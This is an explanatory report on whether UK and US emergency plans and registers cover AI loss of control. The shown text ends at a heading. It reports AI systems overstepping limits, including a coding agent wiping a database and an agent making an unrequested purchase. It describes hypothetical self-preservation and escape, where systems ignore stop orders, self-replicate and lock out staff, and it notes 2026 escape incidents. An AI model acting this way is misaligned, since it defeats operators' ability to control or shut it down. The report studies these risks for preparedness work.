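# The absence of AI loss of control from government contingency plans

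## What is AI loss of control, and what would count as a government plan for it?

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a scientific assessment by more than 100 independent experts, including nominees from over 30 countries and international organisations, defines AI loss of control as one or more artificial intelligence (AI) systems operating outside anyone's control, when regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. The scenarios are hypothetical. Some experts think AI systems will never have the necessary abilities, while others consider even human extinction plausible. Governments routinely prepare for emergencies that may never come, but their published plans mostly treat AI as a tool for attackers or as software that can fail.

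Three hypothetical incidents at a hospital show why the difference matters. In the first, a criminal uses an AI model to write ransomware that locks the patient records. In the second, the hospital's own model recommends wrong drug doses because of an undetected error. In the third, a model that manages the hospital's computers continues a task after its operator has told it to stop, copies itself to servers elsewhere and locks out the staff who try to shut it down. The police can pursue the criminal, and the hospital can withdraw the dosing model and go back to paper, but neither remedy would stop the third model.

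The ransom attack is misuse, in which a person deliberately uses an AI system to cause harm. The wrong doses are a malfunction, in which an AI system fails at its task and causes harm that no person intended. The model that locks out the staff is a misaligned system, meaning one that pursues aims its developers or operators did not intend. Words like "pursues" and "resists" describe such a system's behavior and its consequences, and imply nothing about consciousness.

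The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes two ways misalignment can arise in ordinary training. First, developers may reward a poor stand-in for what they want. In one experiment, feedback on answers made AI systems better at convincing human evaluators that their answers were correct, but did not make the answers more accurate. Second, a system may draw the wrong lesson from its training. Researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that always lay in the same place, and when they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot. For misalignment to become loss of control, the system would also need the ability to evade correction and a setting that gives it enough access and permissions to use that ability.

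One such ability is autonomous replication, in which an AI system copies itself to other computers and keeps running without human help. It matters to emergency planners because switching off one machine would no longer end the incident. In at least one laboratory study, a model copied to new servers what researchers had presented to it as its own code and weights (the learned numbers that determine a model's output). Models still failed at practical steps, such as passing the identity checks for renting cloud computers. The experts concluded that the systems of the time could not cause loss of control, but their evidence was published before December 2025 and so predates the 2026 incidents with autonomous agents.

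Loss of control overlaps with malfunction and misuse. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* classifies it as a malfunction, because the report's glossary counts any failure to operate as intended as one. Emergency planners have reason to keep the two apart, since a system with an ordinary fault doesn't work against the engineers repairing it. A person might also set a system loose on purpose, out of malice or a belief that humans should have less control over AI. That would begin as misuse, but arresting the person would leave the system running. Loss of control can also be passive, when people rely on AI for so many decisions that they gradually lose control themselves. Passive loss of control has no clear starting day, so it fits poorly into a contingency plan, and the discussion below concerns the active kind.

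### Degrees of loss of control

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, a set of voluntary commitments for developers, describes loss of control as humans "losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), at the research organisation Apollo Research, point out that this, read literally, would include failures that already happen. For example, a coding system wiped a company's database despite an instruction to change nothing, and OpenAI's agent Operator bought a product when its user had asked it only to find the cheapest option. Neither incident is serious enough for a government to convene a national crisis committee.

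Stix and colleagues therefore propose three degrees of loss of control. "Deviation" covers events like these two, which cause some harm or inconvenience and are easy to contain. "Bounded loss of control" covers great damage that is difficult but possible to contain, perhaps at great cost. In one scenario, an AI system locks administrators out of critical infrastructure, and hospitals and ports can barely operate until people eventually take the systems offline. "Strict loss of control" covers permanent outcomes of the greatest possible severity, such as human extinction.

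On this scale, a contained incident causes less than about $1.4 billion in economic losses. Stix and colleagues took this threshold from the 2011 Strategic National Risk Assessment and adjusted it for inflation. In that assessment, the US Department of Homeland Security and other agencies counted a cyberattack on data as a national-level event if it cost $1 billion or more. The bounded category extends up to existential catastrophe, the destruction of humanity's long-term potential, so it includes many events usually called catastrophes, such as a war or an engineered pandemic that humanity survives.

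The evidence for the lower threshold, $1.4 billion, is thin. Stix and colleagues read 130 works, found 40 scenarios of loss of control in them, and could estimate a cost for only 12. They scored each of the 12 as 100 × log₁₀(loss in dollars) ÷ log₁₀(5.5 × 10¹⁴), so a loss of $1.4 billion scores 62 and the loss of everything, valued at $550 trillion, scores 100. They classed eight scenarios as bounded and four as strict. The smallest loss was about $30 billion, more than twenty times the threshold, so none of the scenarios is close to it. The threshold comes instead from a US assessment's treatment of one type of cyberattack. The same assessment used a threshold of $100 million for floods, earthquakes and cyberattacks on physical infrastructure. A runaway system that damaged a power grid might therefore count as a national event at roughly a tenth of Apollo's threshold.

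The three degrees are supposed to reflect both severity (how many people an event harms, and how badly) and persistence (how hard it is to interrupt the harm), but Stix and colleagues used the same dollar estimate for both. By cost alone, a system that nobody can stop but that has so far done little damage would rank as a deviation, though an emergency planner might consider it the most urgent case of all. Stix and colleagues do say that their boundaries are not exact, and that some deviations may be early warnings of something worse. At Level 5, the top of a rival scale in the Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk*, corrective measures no longer work, so that level reflects the state of control as well as the harm.

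Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, draws a distinction within the 2026 definition that bears more directly on planning, between cases where regaining control is extremely costly and cases where it is impossible. Responders need a plan for the first kind. A response plan cannot help with the second, so the only useful work is done beforehand, to make such an outcome harder to reach. He also separates adversarial cases, in which a system works to undermine human control, from accidental ones, such as when many AI systems interact too fast for people to intervene. The summary and glossary of the *International AI Safety Report 2026* blur the first distinction by using the phrase "no clear path to regaining control" instead.

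Officials would also need to know when to act, but *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman et al., 2025), a study for the research institute RAND, found no clear thresholds for when an incident should trigger an emergency response. A threshold based on dollar losses would be a poor substitute, because the losses become known only once the damage is under way.

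### What governments plan with

Governments use several instruments to prepare for emergencies. A strategy sets aims and priorities for a period of years. A risk register lists the emergencies for which the government prepares, usually with a score for likelihood and impact. A contingency plan sets out who does what, and with which powers, if a given emergency occurs. A playbook is narrower and gives a team the steps for handling one type of incident. An exercise is a rehearsal, often a tabletop exercise in which officials talk through their decisions in an invented emergency. A statutory power is the legal authority to take actions a plan may require, such as closing premises or requisitioning supplies.

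British pandemic planning shows how these connect. It starts from a reasonable worst-case scenario, which is the worst plausible version of a risk after officials exclude highly unlikely extremes. The UK government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026) describes a scenario in which an unknown pathogen leaves up to half the population ill. Officials give it the top impact score, 5 out of 5, and a likelihood of 5–25% within five years. A company can use the scenario to work out how it would cope with half its staff off sick, and the health service can use it to plan for several years of extra demand.

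A high place on the register also brings political attention. In the foreword to the implementation report for the *UK Biological Security Strategy* (2026), ministers said that one reason to take biological risks seriously is that they regularly appear at the top of the register.

The UK government makes lead departments responsible for planning for every risk in the National Security Risk Assessment, the internal assessment behind the public register. The Department of Health and Social Care leads on pandemics. Its *Pandemic preparedness strategy* covers matters such as sharing information with other countries and protecting supply chains. According to the department's *UK government approach to implementing the strategy (England only)*, it will lead the work together with the Cabinet Office, the ministry that coordinates the others. The document's funding commitments include £80 million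 for research units on infectious disease and emergency preparedness.

Contingency plans and playbooks turn those aims into duties for particular people, and exercises, such as those in the UK government's National Exercising Programme, test whether those people can carry them out. All of this depends on the law. The UK government (2026) describes the Civil Contingencies Act 2004 as a national framework for crisis response, and it has called for views ahead of a review of the Act. A plan can't give officials powers they lack in law, and officials who have the powers but no plan must work out how to use them while the emergency unfolds.

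The UK's arrangements for a national power cut illustrate the division of labour. The government expects the energy department to work with the grid operator on restoring electricity. Other departments look after their own sectors, such as hospitals and schools, and the Cabinet Office coordinates. A plan for loss of control would have to assign similar roles. One department would work with AI developers and data-centre operators on containment, which means stopping the system from spreading, acquiring resources or doing further harm. Others would deal with any disruption in the meantime.

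### Four tests of coverage

A government may have some of these instruments and lack others, so whether it has a plan is seldom a yes-or-no question. Four tests allow a comparison between countries. They were devised for that purpose and have no official standing.

| Test | What passes | What falls short |
|---|---|---|
| Named | An official document names loss of control as something that could happen | A document mentions AI only as an aid to attackers, a source of false information or a technology that can fail |
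| Assessed | Officials publish a likelihood and an impact for it | A general warning that the risk is serious or uncertain |
| Given a lead body and response steps | A document makes a particular body responsible and sets out what responders do | A body studies or monitors AI but has no duties in an emergency |
| Rehearsed | Officials have practised their response to loss of control | Officials have practised only for a cyberattack by people or an accidental outage |

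Mentioning AI in general is not enough to pass the first test. In February 2026 a member of parliament asked whether the next edition of the British register would include loss-of-control scenarios. The reply, reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), was that the 2025 edition referred to the challenges of AI as a chronic risk. In British usage, a chronic risk is a long-term pressure that erodes security or prosperity, while an acute risk is a discrete event that needs an emergency response. The reply left open whether the register would include loss of control. Laws can pass the first test without going further. The EU's Code of Practice lists loss of control among the risks that developers should assess and mitigate, but this duty on companies is not a plan for what the government does when mitigation fails.

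To apply the second test, assessors would first have to choose a period over which to estimate the likelihood of AI loss of control. British officials use two years for malicious risks and five for other risks, because they consider malicious threats to change faster. A misaligned system is not a malicious person, but it is also not much like a non-malicious risk such as a flood, so neither period clearly applies.

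A government could also pass these tests and still cope badly, because they show only whether planning exists, not whether it would work. The National Audit Office's *The government's preparedness for the COVID-19 pandemic* (2021) recorded that the Cabinet Office was responsible for coordinating plans for major emergencies and the health department for planning for the health effects. The UK government has since accepted that it was not as prepared for COVID-19 as it should have been.

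They also cover only what governments publish. The UK government's *National Risk Register 2026* (2026) calls the register the "external version" of the security assessment, and the government states in its guide that it does not publish or list some highly sensitive areas. What it keeps secret also changes over time. The BBC's *Future pandemic and extreme weather among key threats to UK* reported that, according to officials, the 2023 edition included some previously classified information. If no plan is public, a government may not have written one or may not have released it. The country sections therefore show only that AI loss of control is absent from published planning.

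That absence matters even if ministers and intelligence agencies have a classified plan they could act on. The businesses, local responders and voluntary organisations that use the public register could not prepare from a plan they had not seen, and some of them would run the computers that a response had to shut down.

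## How do national risk registers classify advanced AI?

British officials classify AI both as a chronic risk, which they describe but don't score, and as something that makes acute risks such as cyber attacks worse. An AI system that escapes its operators' control and has to be stopped within days fits neither category well. The UK's National Risk Register is useful for understanding why, because the government publishes the main rules behind it.

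The register dates from 2008. It grew from 38 risks in the 2020 edition to 89 in 2023, when the government released many risks that had appeared only in its confidential assessment, according to *Response to the National Risk Register 2023*, by the British think tank Centre for Long-Term Resilience. The 2026 edition has 87 standalone risks and 8 linked scenarios.

### How officials choose and score risks

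According to the Cabinet Office's *National Risk Register* website, a risk qualifies for the register if it would have a substantial national impact on the UK's safety, security or critical systems. The matrix of likelihood and impact covers only acute risks.

Officials write a reasonable worst-case scenario for each acute risk. For river flooding, the scenario is a two-week flood in a large urban area, which loses services such as electricity and telecommunications for several weeks. The likelihood score is the chance of that scenario, not of any flood. Specialists inside government and panels from industry, academia, charities and local bodies then challenge the assessments.

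The UK government scores both likelihood and impact from 1 to 5:

| Score | Likelihood within the time window | Impact |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Below 0.2% | Minor |
| 2 | 0.2–1% | Limited |
| 3 | 1–5% | Moderate |
| 4 | 5–25% | Significant |
| 5 | Above 25% | Catastrophic |

The impact score depends on the most severe consequences across seven areas: human welfare, essential services, the economy, public behaviour, security, the international order and the environment. Even a "moderate" impact can mean up to 200 deaths, 400 casualties and a cost of hundreds of millions of pounds, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Government Updates UK’s National Risk Register with Cyber Warnings*.

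Each likelihood boundary is five times the one below it, so a score of 4 covers any chance from 5% to 25%. The government labels this band "High" in its guide's discussion of pandemics, while Infosecurity Magazine gives the description "highly unlikely" for a cyber attack on data centres in the same band. Both labels are defensible, since a 10% chance is low in ordinary speech but high for a national emergency.

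The UK's national risk register includes unlikely risks. The government counts a national power cut among the country's most significant risks, although it considers a total failure of the network highly unlikely. It also lists a nuclear miscalculation that does not involve the UK or its allies, although officials can't estimate its likelihood from the frequency of past nuclear wars.

The UK government's *Chronic Risks Analysis*, produced jointly by the Cabinet Office and the Government Office for Science, does not place chronic risks on the risk matrix. It explains that assessments based on probability work less well for systemic, enduring problems. Its analysts gathered evidence, used workshops and existing scenarios to explore possible futures, and mapped which chronic and acute risks were most likely to affect each other. Each entry describes the current state of a risk and how it might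 develop. The mitigations are examples that may not represent current policy, so an entry is not a contingency plan.

### AI in the editions of 2023, 2025 and 2026

The foreword to the 2023 edition of the UK government's *National Risk Register* describes AI as a technology that is transforming the world and brings both opportunities and risks. The 2025 edition referred to AI as a chronic risk, and on 8 July 2025 the government published the *Chronic risks analysis* (2025), its first assessment specifically of medium- and long-term risks. The analysis covers 26 risks, including "Impacts from use and capability of artificial intelligence", which it places under the technology theme with cyber threats, reliance on digital platforms and the dominance of global technology companies.

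The UK government also gives organisations an example of how to combine chronic risks into a scenario. In the example, criminals use AI to design ransomware, companies try to hire more people to defend themselves, and a shortage of skilled workers leaves many companies vulnerable. The example describes misuse of AI, and the companies face a familiar problem, although AI has made the attacks more numerous and severe.

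The government encourages these workshops to consider less likely events than the register's rules allow. Participants may look 20 or more years ahead, and the government suggests an exercise in which they reject nothing as too improbable. For the register, officials look two or five years ahead and exclude highly unlikely extremes. A workshop could therefore consider a runaway AI system but would not score it, and the officials who score risks might exclude the more extreme versions before scoring.

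The 2026 register covers AI mainly through its effects on other risks. At every update, the officials responsible for a risk must show how chronic risks, including AI, appear in acute events, interact with them and make them worse. The UK government gives the example of cyber attacks, which AI can automate, making them faster and more efficient and allowing less skilled people to carry them out.

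The Cabinet Office press release *Risk of democratic interference added to National Risk Register* (2026) announced seven new risks, including cyber attacks on data infrastructure, water infrastructure and police systems, and cited the rapid increase in AI's sophistication and spread. Darren Jones, the chief secretary to the prime minister, said that AI offered criminals new ways to carry out cyber attacks, as well as large opportunities for the economy and security.

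"Digital resilience failure" is the new risk closest to loss of control. Officials based it on the global IT outage of July 2024, which began with a faulty software update from the security company CrowdStrike. The malfunction disabled computers, but the software did not work against the engineers who repaired them. Another new risk covers disruption to data infrastructure not caused by a cyber attack.

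None of the new risks in the UK government's guide involves an AI system acting against its operators, and the guide does not mention loss of control. This is only weak evidence about the register itself, because the guide is a 24-page introduction and the register's fuller accounts of each risk could still mention loss of control.

Asking how AI worsens existing risks is a reasonable way to update a register, but it starts from events already on the list. Officials responsible for cyber attacks would naturally ask how AI helps an attacker, but they have less reason to ask what happens when there is no attacker and the AI system itself has to be stopped. Unless loss of control has its own scenario, answering that question might not be anyone's responsibility.

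### The science department's AI risk register

Loss of control appears in another government register. In February 2026, the independent MP Iqbal Mohamed asked about including it in the next National Risk Register. In an answer reproduced by Parallel Parliament, the Cabinet Office minister Dan Jarvis said on 25 February that the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology has its own AI risk register. That register covers risks to national security, defence, the economy and society, and includes loss-of-control scenarios.

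The minister's answer to parliament shows that British officials have considered loss of control and written it down. That is just enough for the UK to pass the first of the four tests, that an official document names loss of control. The answer doesn't show that the UK passes the other three, because Jarvis gave no likelihood or impact, named no body to lead a response and mentioned no exercise. He also didn't say whether the scenarios concern sudden emergencies or a gradual loss of human influence.

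Lead departments have to plan for every risk in the classified National Security Risk Assessment. If loss of control scenarios are only in the science department's register, that duty does not automatically apply to them. The answer does not rule out that the classified assessment includes them too.

Jarvis said the government kept all its risks under review to make sure it had the most appropriate scenarios, but he did not promise to add loss of control to the public register. The line about reviewing risks was a stock reply. The same sentence appears in the Cabinet Office's *National Security* (2024), an answer to a different MP about the publication of the 2025 edition. Kanishka Narayan, a minister in the science department, was no more specific on 5 March 2026. He said the government was preparing for emerging AI risks, including very rapid progress with transformative effects on society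 and national security, in an answer that Parallel Parliament also reproduces.

A public body can publish a specialist assessment alongside the national risk register. The UK Health Security Agency's *Health Security Risk Assessment (HSRA)* (2026), published in June 2026, covers a selection of the most significant health threats over the next five years and is meant to give more detail than the national register. In a similar document on AI, the government could leave out sensitive details and still tell hospitals, data-centre operators and local responders what kind of event it had in mind.

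### Placing a loss-of-control event on the matrix

Suppose a company uses an AI system to manage maintenance at several British data centres. The system continues a task after staff tell it to stop, copies itself to rented computers elsewhere and changes the passwords staff need to regain access. The operators have to shut the sites down, and hospitals, banks and ports lose services for two weeks. This scenario resembles what Stix and colleagues call bounded loss of control, in which the damage is great and containment is difficult but possible.

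This event is acute under the British definition because it starts at a particular time and needs an emergency response. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) treats sudden and gradual loss of control as two separate risks. Calling AI a chronic risk suits the gradual kind, in which people slowly hand over more decisions, but it would be a poor reason to leave the sudden kind off the matrix. The government already gives cyber security both a chronic entry and acute scenarios, and could do the same for AI.

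#### Impact

Officials could begin with a similar scenario they have already scored, the new one for a cyber attack on data infrastructure, in which attackers disrupt one or more shared data centres. Recovery takes several days to weeks, and restoring information could take years. Infosecurity Magazine reports that this scenario's impact is rated moderate, a score of 3. An AI incident with the same consequences would get the same score. If copies of the AI system kept breaking back into repaired computers, the outage would last longer and the score might rise to 4 or 5.

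The impact scale doesn't separately measure how hard an event is to stop. A system that had spread to thousands of computers but done little damage would score only 1 or 2 if officials counted only the harm so far. They could include later harm in their scenario, but they would have to guess what the system would do next. They have a similar but less severe problem with an unknown pathogen, whose effects they also have to assume.

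The scale also stops at 5, so a severe pandemic that society survives would receive the same impact score as an event that kills everyone. This limits how well the matrix can compare catastrophes, but it would not stop officials from listing loss of control.

#### The time window

The UK government assesses the likelihood of malicious risks over two years and of all other risks over five. No one intends harm in the data-centre example, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* classes loss of control as a malfunction, so a literal reading of the rule would give it the five-year window. But the government uses the shorter window for malicious risks because they change quickly, and AI systems do too.

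The choice between a two-year and a five-year period can change the score. If the chance of the event stays constant over time and *p* is the chance that it happens within five years, the chance within two years is 1 − (1 − *p*)^(2/5). The percentages below are illustrative, not estimates of the actual risk.

| Chance within five years | Score | Equivalent chance within two years | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
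| 2% | 3 | 0.8% | 2 |
| 10% | 4 | 4.1% | 3 |
| 15% | 4 | 6.3% | 4 |
| 30% | 5 | 13.3% | 4 |

Moving to the two-year window lowers the score from 4 to 3 for any five-year chance between 5% and about 12%. The assumption of a constant chance is also doubtful. If systems become more capable and companies give them more access each year, most of the five-year risk may fall in the last three years, which a two-year assessment would leave out. Officials could correct for this by raising the score in later editions, if they updated the register often enough. Publishing both figures would be simpler.

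#### Likelihood without past cases

Whichever window they chose, officials would have to rely on judgement to estimate the probability, because they have no record of past national emergencies of this kind to calculate it from. They must do the same for a nuclear miscalculation between other countries.

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a Delphi study of AI risks that recruited 272 experts from around the world. In a Delphi study, experts answer over several rounds and can revise their views after seeing the group's responses. British officials could use the same method for a specific scenario, with a fixed time window and an agreed description of the harm.

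Without those details, an expert's percentage is hard to place on the matrix. DiMolfetta (2026), in *Dozens of current, former officials see at least a 10% chance humans*, reported on a survey in which dozens of respondents put the chance of losing control of AI at 10% or more. Nearly half of all respondents served or had served in the US Defense Department. A 10% chance within five years would score 4. If the same 10% were spread evenly over a century, the chance within five years would be about 0.5%, which would score 2. The headline's phrase "humans lose control of AI" also suggests something much larger than a two-week outage at some data centres, so even an answer with a time frame would not give the likelihood of the smaller event. The number of officials at or above 10% means little without the other respondents' answers.

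A stronger objection to scoring this risk is that nobody yet knows how to assess it well. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) includes loss-of-control risk assessment as one of five topics under risk assessment. A precise British score could give the false impression that scientists had settled the matter. But the likelihood bands are wide, and officials could explain how much the experts disagreed. If they leave the event out, users of the register may conclude that they do not need to prepare for it.

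#### Which extremes to exclude

Officials must also decide which versions of the event are too unlikely to plan for. They would probably exclude what Stix and colleagues call strict loss of control, which is permanent and as severe as possible. Excluding it is sensible for much emergency planning. A hospital can buy generators and keep paper records for a two-week outage, but it can't usefully prepare for human extinction.

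The same rule could remove the part of the scenario that makes it a loss of control. Some experts doubt that AI systems will ever be able to evade a determined effort to shut them down. If officials agreed, they might keep the two-week outage but drop the copies that survive on other computers, even though those copies are why responders would need different powers and skills. The remaining scenario would look like an ordinary digital failure, and the government could conclude that its existing plans covered it.

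Whether officials can reasonably call an outcome a highly unlikely extreme depends largely on what they compare it with. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a system escapes control within five years, and a 20% chance that nobody can stop it once it has escaped. An unstoppable escape is then fairly likely if a system escapes, and its overall chance is 2%, which is enough for a likelihood score of 3. If the chance that nobody can stop an escaped system is 1% instead, the overall chance is 0.1%. That is in the lowest band, and officials would have a much better case for calling the outcome a highly unlikely extreme.

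If the hypothetical incident had a 10% chance of happening within five years and did as much damage as the cyber attack on data centres, it would score 3 for impact and 3 or 4 for likelihood, depending on the assessment period. Officials who thought it far less likely could still include it with a likelihood score of 1, which covers chances below 0.2%.

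## What do United States federal emergency plans cover?

No emergency plan the US federal government had published by early October 2026 names AI loss of control. The plan for cyber incidents comes closest because it can cover an event with no human attacker, although much of the FBI's role under the plan is to find an attacker. A bill before the Senate and a California law do mention loss of control. On 4 October 2026 President Donald Trump announced a group that will review how the government learns of AI incidents and responds to them.

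### The National Response Framework

The National Response Framework is the federal government's general guide to emergencies. The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) published the fourth edition in 2019. The framework uses all-hazards planning, which means preparing functions such as shelter, communications and coordination for use in emergencies of any cause. It divides this work into 15 support functions and gives each a federal coordinator, such as the Department of Energy for energy.

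Incident annexes add detail for particular kinds of emergency. They cover biological incidents, nuclear and radiological incidents, oil and chemical spills, threats to food and agriculture, and long power outages, but there is no annex for AI. If an AI system shut down part of the electricity grid, officials could use the power-outage annex to restore power and help the people affected, but that annex has no instructions for stopping the system.

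The framework therefore fails all four tests. It does assign lead bodies for many of the consequences, and those assignments would still apply if an AI system were the cause.

### Cyber plans without a human attacker

The National Cyber Incident Response Plan, first published in 2016, describes how federal agencies, states and companies work together on serious cyber incidents. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of the Department of Homeland Security, released a draft revision, the *National Cyber Incident Response Plan Update* (2024), which does not mention AI. CISA stopped taking comments on 14 February 2025, according to its web page *The National Cyber Incident Response Plan (NCIRP)*. In August 2025 the page still offered only the draft and the 2016 plan, and no final version appears to have followed.

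Both versions are based on a 2016 presidential directive. It defines a cyber incident as an event on or through a computer network that harms, or is about to harm, the confidentiality, integrity or availability of computers, the information on them or the infrastructure they control. The definition does not require the event to be intentional.

If the maintenance system in the British example had instead escaped from data centres in Virginia and locked staff out, and hospitals and banks were losing services, the event would meet the definition. Under CISA's draft plan, agencies in the Cyber Response Group, a White House committee, would agree on its severity. If they could not agree, the National Security Council would decide. The plan's procedures begin at Level 2 of a severity scale. At Level 3 or above, an incident is "significant", meaning it is likely to cause demonstrable harm to national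 security, the economy, public health or similar interests. The government could then form a Cyber Unified Coordination Group to coordinate the response.

The severity scale fits AI loss of control less well than the definition does. The 2016 version has a column for the intended consequence of an incident, such as stealing information or committing a financial crime. Officials could not sensibly fill in that column for a system that was finishing a cancelled maintenance task, but they could still use the scale's general definitions, which concern the effect on the country.

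The draft divides the response into four lines of effort, and most of them would work without a human attacker:

| Line of effort | Federal lead | In an incident with no human attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Asset response | CISA | CISA can still help owners protect and repair their computers |
| Threat response | Justice Department and FBI | Investigators can collect evidence, but may find nobody to pursue |
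| Intelligence support | Office of the Director of National Intelligence | Analysts can still share what they know about the incident |
| Affected entity response | The federal agency affected, if there is one | The organisation still manages its own recovery |

One threat response task is to "investigate and identify perpetrating threat actors" so that law enforcement can pursue or prosecute them. This fits a case where someone released the system on purpose. If the system escaped from a company that was trying to contain it, investigators could trace the company, but prosecuting its managers wouldn't stop copies of the system. Another task is to disrupt threat actors until their capabilities are "degraded or destroyed", if necessary with help from technology companies. Officials could apply this task to the AI system itself if they were willing to call it a threat actor, which the draft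 neither permits nor forbids.

Officials may already have had to consider whether a breach by an AI system counts as a cyber incident. Khaleej Times' *Trump names national intelligence chief* (2026) reports that autonomous OpenAI systems escaped their constraints in a series of incidents that began in July 2026 with a breach of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Such a breach compromises a company's computers, so it counts as a cyber incident even if no person ordered it. Whether it counts as a significant cyber incident depends on the harm it causes.

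The plan gives the government few powers over private companies. It is voluntary for everyone outside the federal government. A company that suffers an incident leads its own response, and CISA helps on request. Federal civilian agencies must follow CISA's emergency directives. In the Virginia example, CISA could direct a civilian agency to act on the agency's own computers, but under this plan it could only advise the data centres' owner. Whether the president could compel the owner under emergency powers is a separate legal question.

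On the four tests, the cyber plan has lead bodies and response procedures for cyber incidents in general, and CISA is legally required to exercise it. But the plan doesn't name or assess AI loss of control, and an exercise about foreign hackers would not count as a rehearsal for loss of control. CISA left room for more detailed documents, including plans for specific contingencies, and one of those plans could cover loss of control.

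#### CISA's AI playbook and exercises

CISA has also prepared for incidents involving AI systems. Its *Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC) Artificial Intelligence Cyber Tabletop Exercise Series* describes two tabletop exercises it ran with companies, federal agencies and international partners. CISA wanted to find out what responders need to know beyond the facts of a conventional cyber incident, and how government and industry should share that information. It used the lessons in a playbook it published in January 2025.

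The playbook guides companies and agencies that choose to share information about incidents and vulnerabilities in AI systems. Companies can use it even when there is no human attacker, because a vulnerability can exist before anyone attacks it. But the playbook is still about AI security, a field usually concerned with people breaking into systems or manipulating them. The exercises are the closest these documents come to a rehearsal, but CISA describes them as practice for "AI security incidents" and does not mention a system that resists its operators.

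#### The AI Action Plan

The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 has a passage on the federal government's ability to respond to AI incidents. The stated reason is that AI systems may fail, and that the government should limit the effects on critical services when they do. Because this covers malfunctions, the passage allows for an incident with no human attacker.

According to Cybersecurity Dive, one recommendation is for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, to work with industry to include AI in incident-response teams' standards, response frameworks and technical equipment. The equipment includes "fly-away kits", the portable tools that responders take to an affected site.

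Another recommendation is for CISA to revise its playbooks for cyber incidents in federal agencies. R Street Institute's *Cyber and National Security Implications of America’s AI Action Plan* explains that the revision would require agencies' information-security chiefs to coordinate with their chief AI officers, senior privacy officials and CAISI, and that agencies would then update their own playbooks to match. This could help in a loss-of-control incident, because the people who run an agency's AI systems would already know the people who defend its computers. IAPP's *White House unveils AI Action Plan* reports that the administration also wants best-practice standards for private companies to include AI incident response.

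These are recommendations for writing plans, so whether loss of control is covered would depend on what agencies put in them. An agency could follow all of them by adding material only on faulty software and hackers who tamper with AI models. The passage assigns CAISI and CISA preparatory work but does not appoint either to lead the response to a runaway system.

### The Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act

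Congress ordered a much broader assessment in December 2022, when it passed the Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act as part of the annual defense authorization act. The law required the secretary of homeland security and the head of FEMA to coordinate an assessment of events that could seriously harm human civilization worldwide over the next 30 years. It had to cover pandemics, nuclear war, asteroid and comet impacts, supervolcanoes, sudden and severe climate change, and threats from emerging technologies.

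The law does not name AI in that list, but it covers threats from emerging technologies whether they are "intentional or accidental". The assessors could therefore consider catastrophes that a technology causes without anyone intending them, which the cyber plan does not address.

RAND researchers wrote *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment*, published in October 2024, for the Department of Homeland Security and FEMA. They chose AI as one of six threats. In their assessment, AI could worsen other catastrophes, including nuclear war and pandemics. It could also destabilise economies, governments and critical infrastructure, or lead to human disempowerment.

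The first of these resembles the British approach to AI. Disempowerment overlaps with loss of control but could also happen gradually. RAND described the AI risk as highly uncertain. The assessment is still the closest the federal government has come to passing the first two tests, because it covers a risk much like loss of control, including how likely and how damaging it might be. However, a contractor wrote it, and its conclusions on likelihood are too imprecise to place the risk on a matrix like the British one.

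The law then required Homeland Security to add an annex to the federal government's operational plans, containing a strategy for protecting the health, safety and welfare of civilians in a catastrophe. The department also had to test the strategy in an exercise within a year of adding the annex. Neither the annex nor a report of such an exercise appears to be public.

Even a published annex might contain little about AI. The law requires a strategy for supplying people's basic needs and coordinating with state and local governments, whatever the cause of the disaster. That would be valuable in an AI catastrophe, but the law does not require a strategy for containing an AI system, so FEMA could comply fully and still have no steps for doing so.

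### Bills and laws that name loss of control

A former federal rule came close to naming AI loss of control. President Joe Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI required developers of the most powerful models to report their safety tests. Its definition of such models included evading human control through deception as one of several dangerous abilities. President Donald Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

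A Senate bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, is more explicit. Republican Josh Hawley introduced it on 29 September 2025 for himself and Democrat Richard Blumenthal, according to AGORA's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025), an entry in a database of AI laws and policies. In the text from US Congress, the definition of an "adverse AI incident" begins with "a loss-of-control scenario". Separate items cover threats to critical infrastructure and the risk that an adversary turns AI into a weapon. Unlike the federal emergency plans, the bill distinguishes loss of control from misuse.

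The bill would give the Department of Energy 90 days from enactment to set up a program for testing advanced AI systems for dangerous behavior. Companies that did not comply would face fines of at least $1 million a day. The test results could give officials some evidence of how likely loss of control is.

The Senate referred the bill to the Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation on the day Hawley introduced it. Congress had taken no further action on it by June 2026, according to Legisletter's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025). The US House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a separate proposal from July 2026, would provide for federal oversight of how companies develop and deploy the most advanced models.

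#### California's reporting law

California already has a law that covers loss of control, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which took effect in January 2026. It requires large developers to publish how they assess and manage catastrophic risks, including the risk that a model evades the control of its developer or user. A risk counts as catastrophic only if a single incident could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage.

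Developers must also report "critical safety incidents" to California's Office of Emergency Services, normally within 15 days of discovering them. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. Critical safety incidents include cases where loss of control of a model causes death or bodily injury. They also include cases where a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, if this shows a materially greater catastrophic risk.

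The definition of loss of control requires an injury, so it would not cover a system that had copied itself to hundreds of computers but hurt nobody, though the developer might have to report the system under the rule on deception. This matters for emergency planning because the best time to contain such a system would be before it injured anyone.

SB 53 passes the first test because it names loss of control. It also makes an emergency office responsible for receiving the reports, which goes further than the federal plans. It falls short of the third test because it doesn't specify what that office must do when a report arrives. It also doesn't require the state to rehearse a response.

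### The White House Accord

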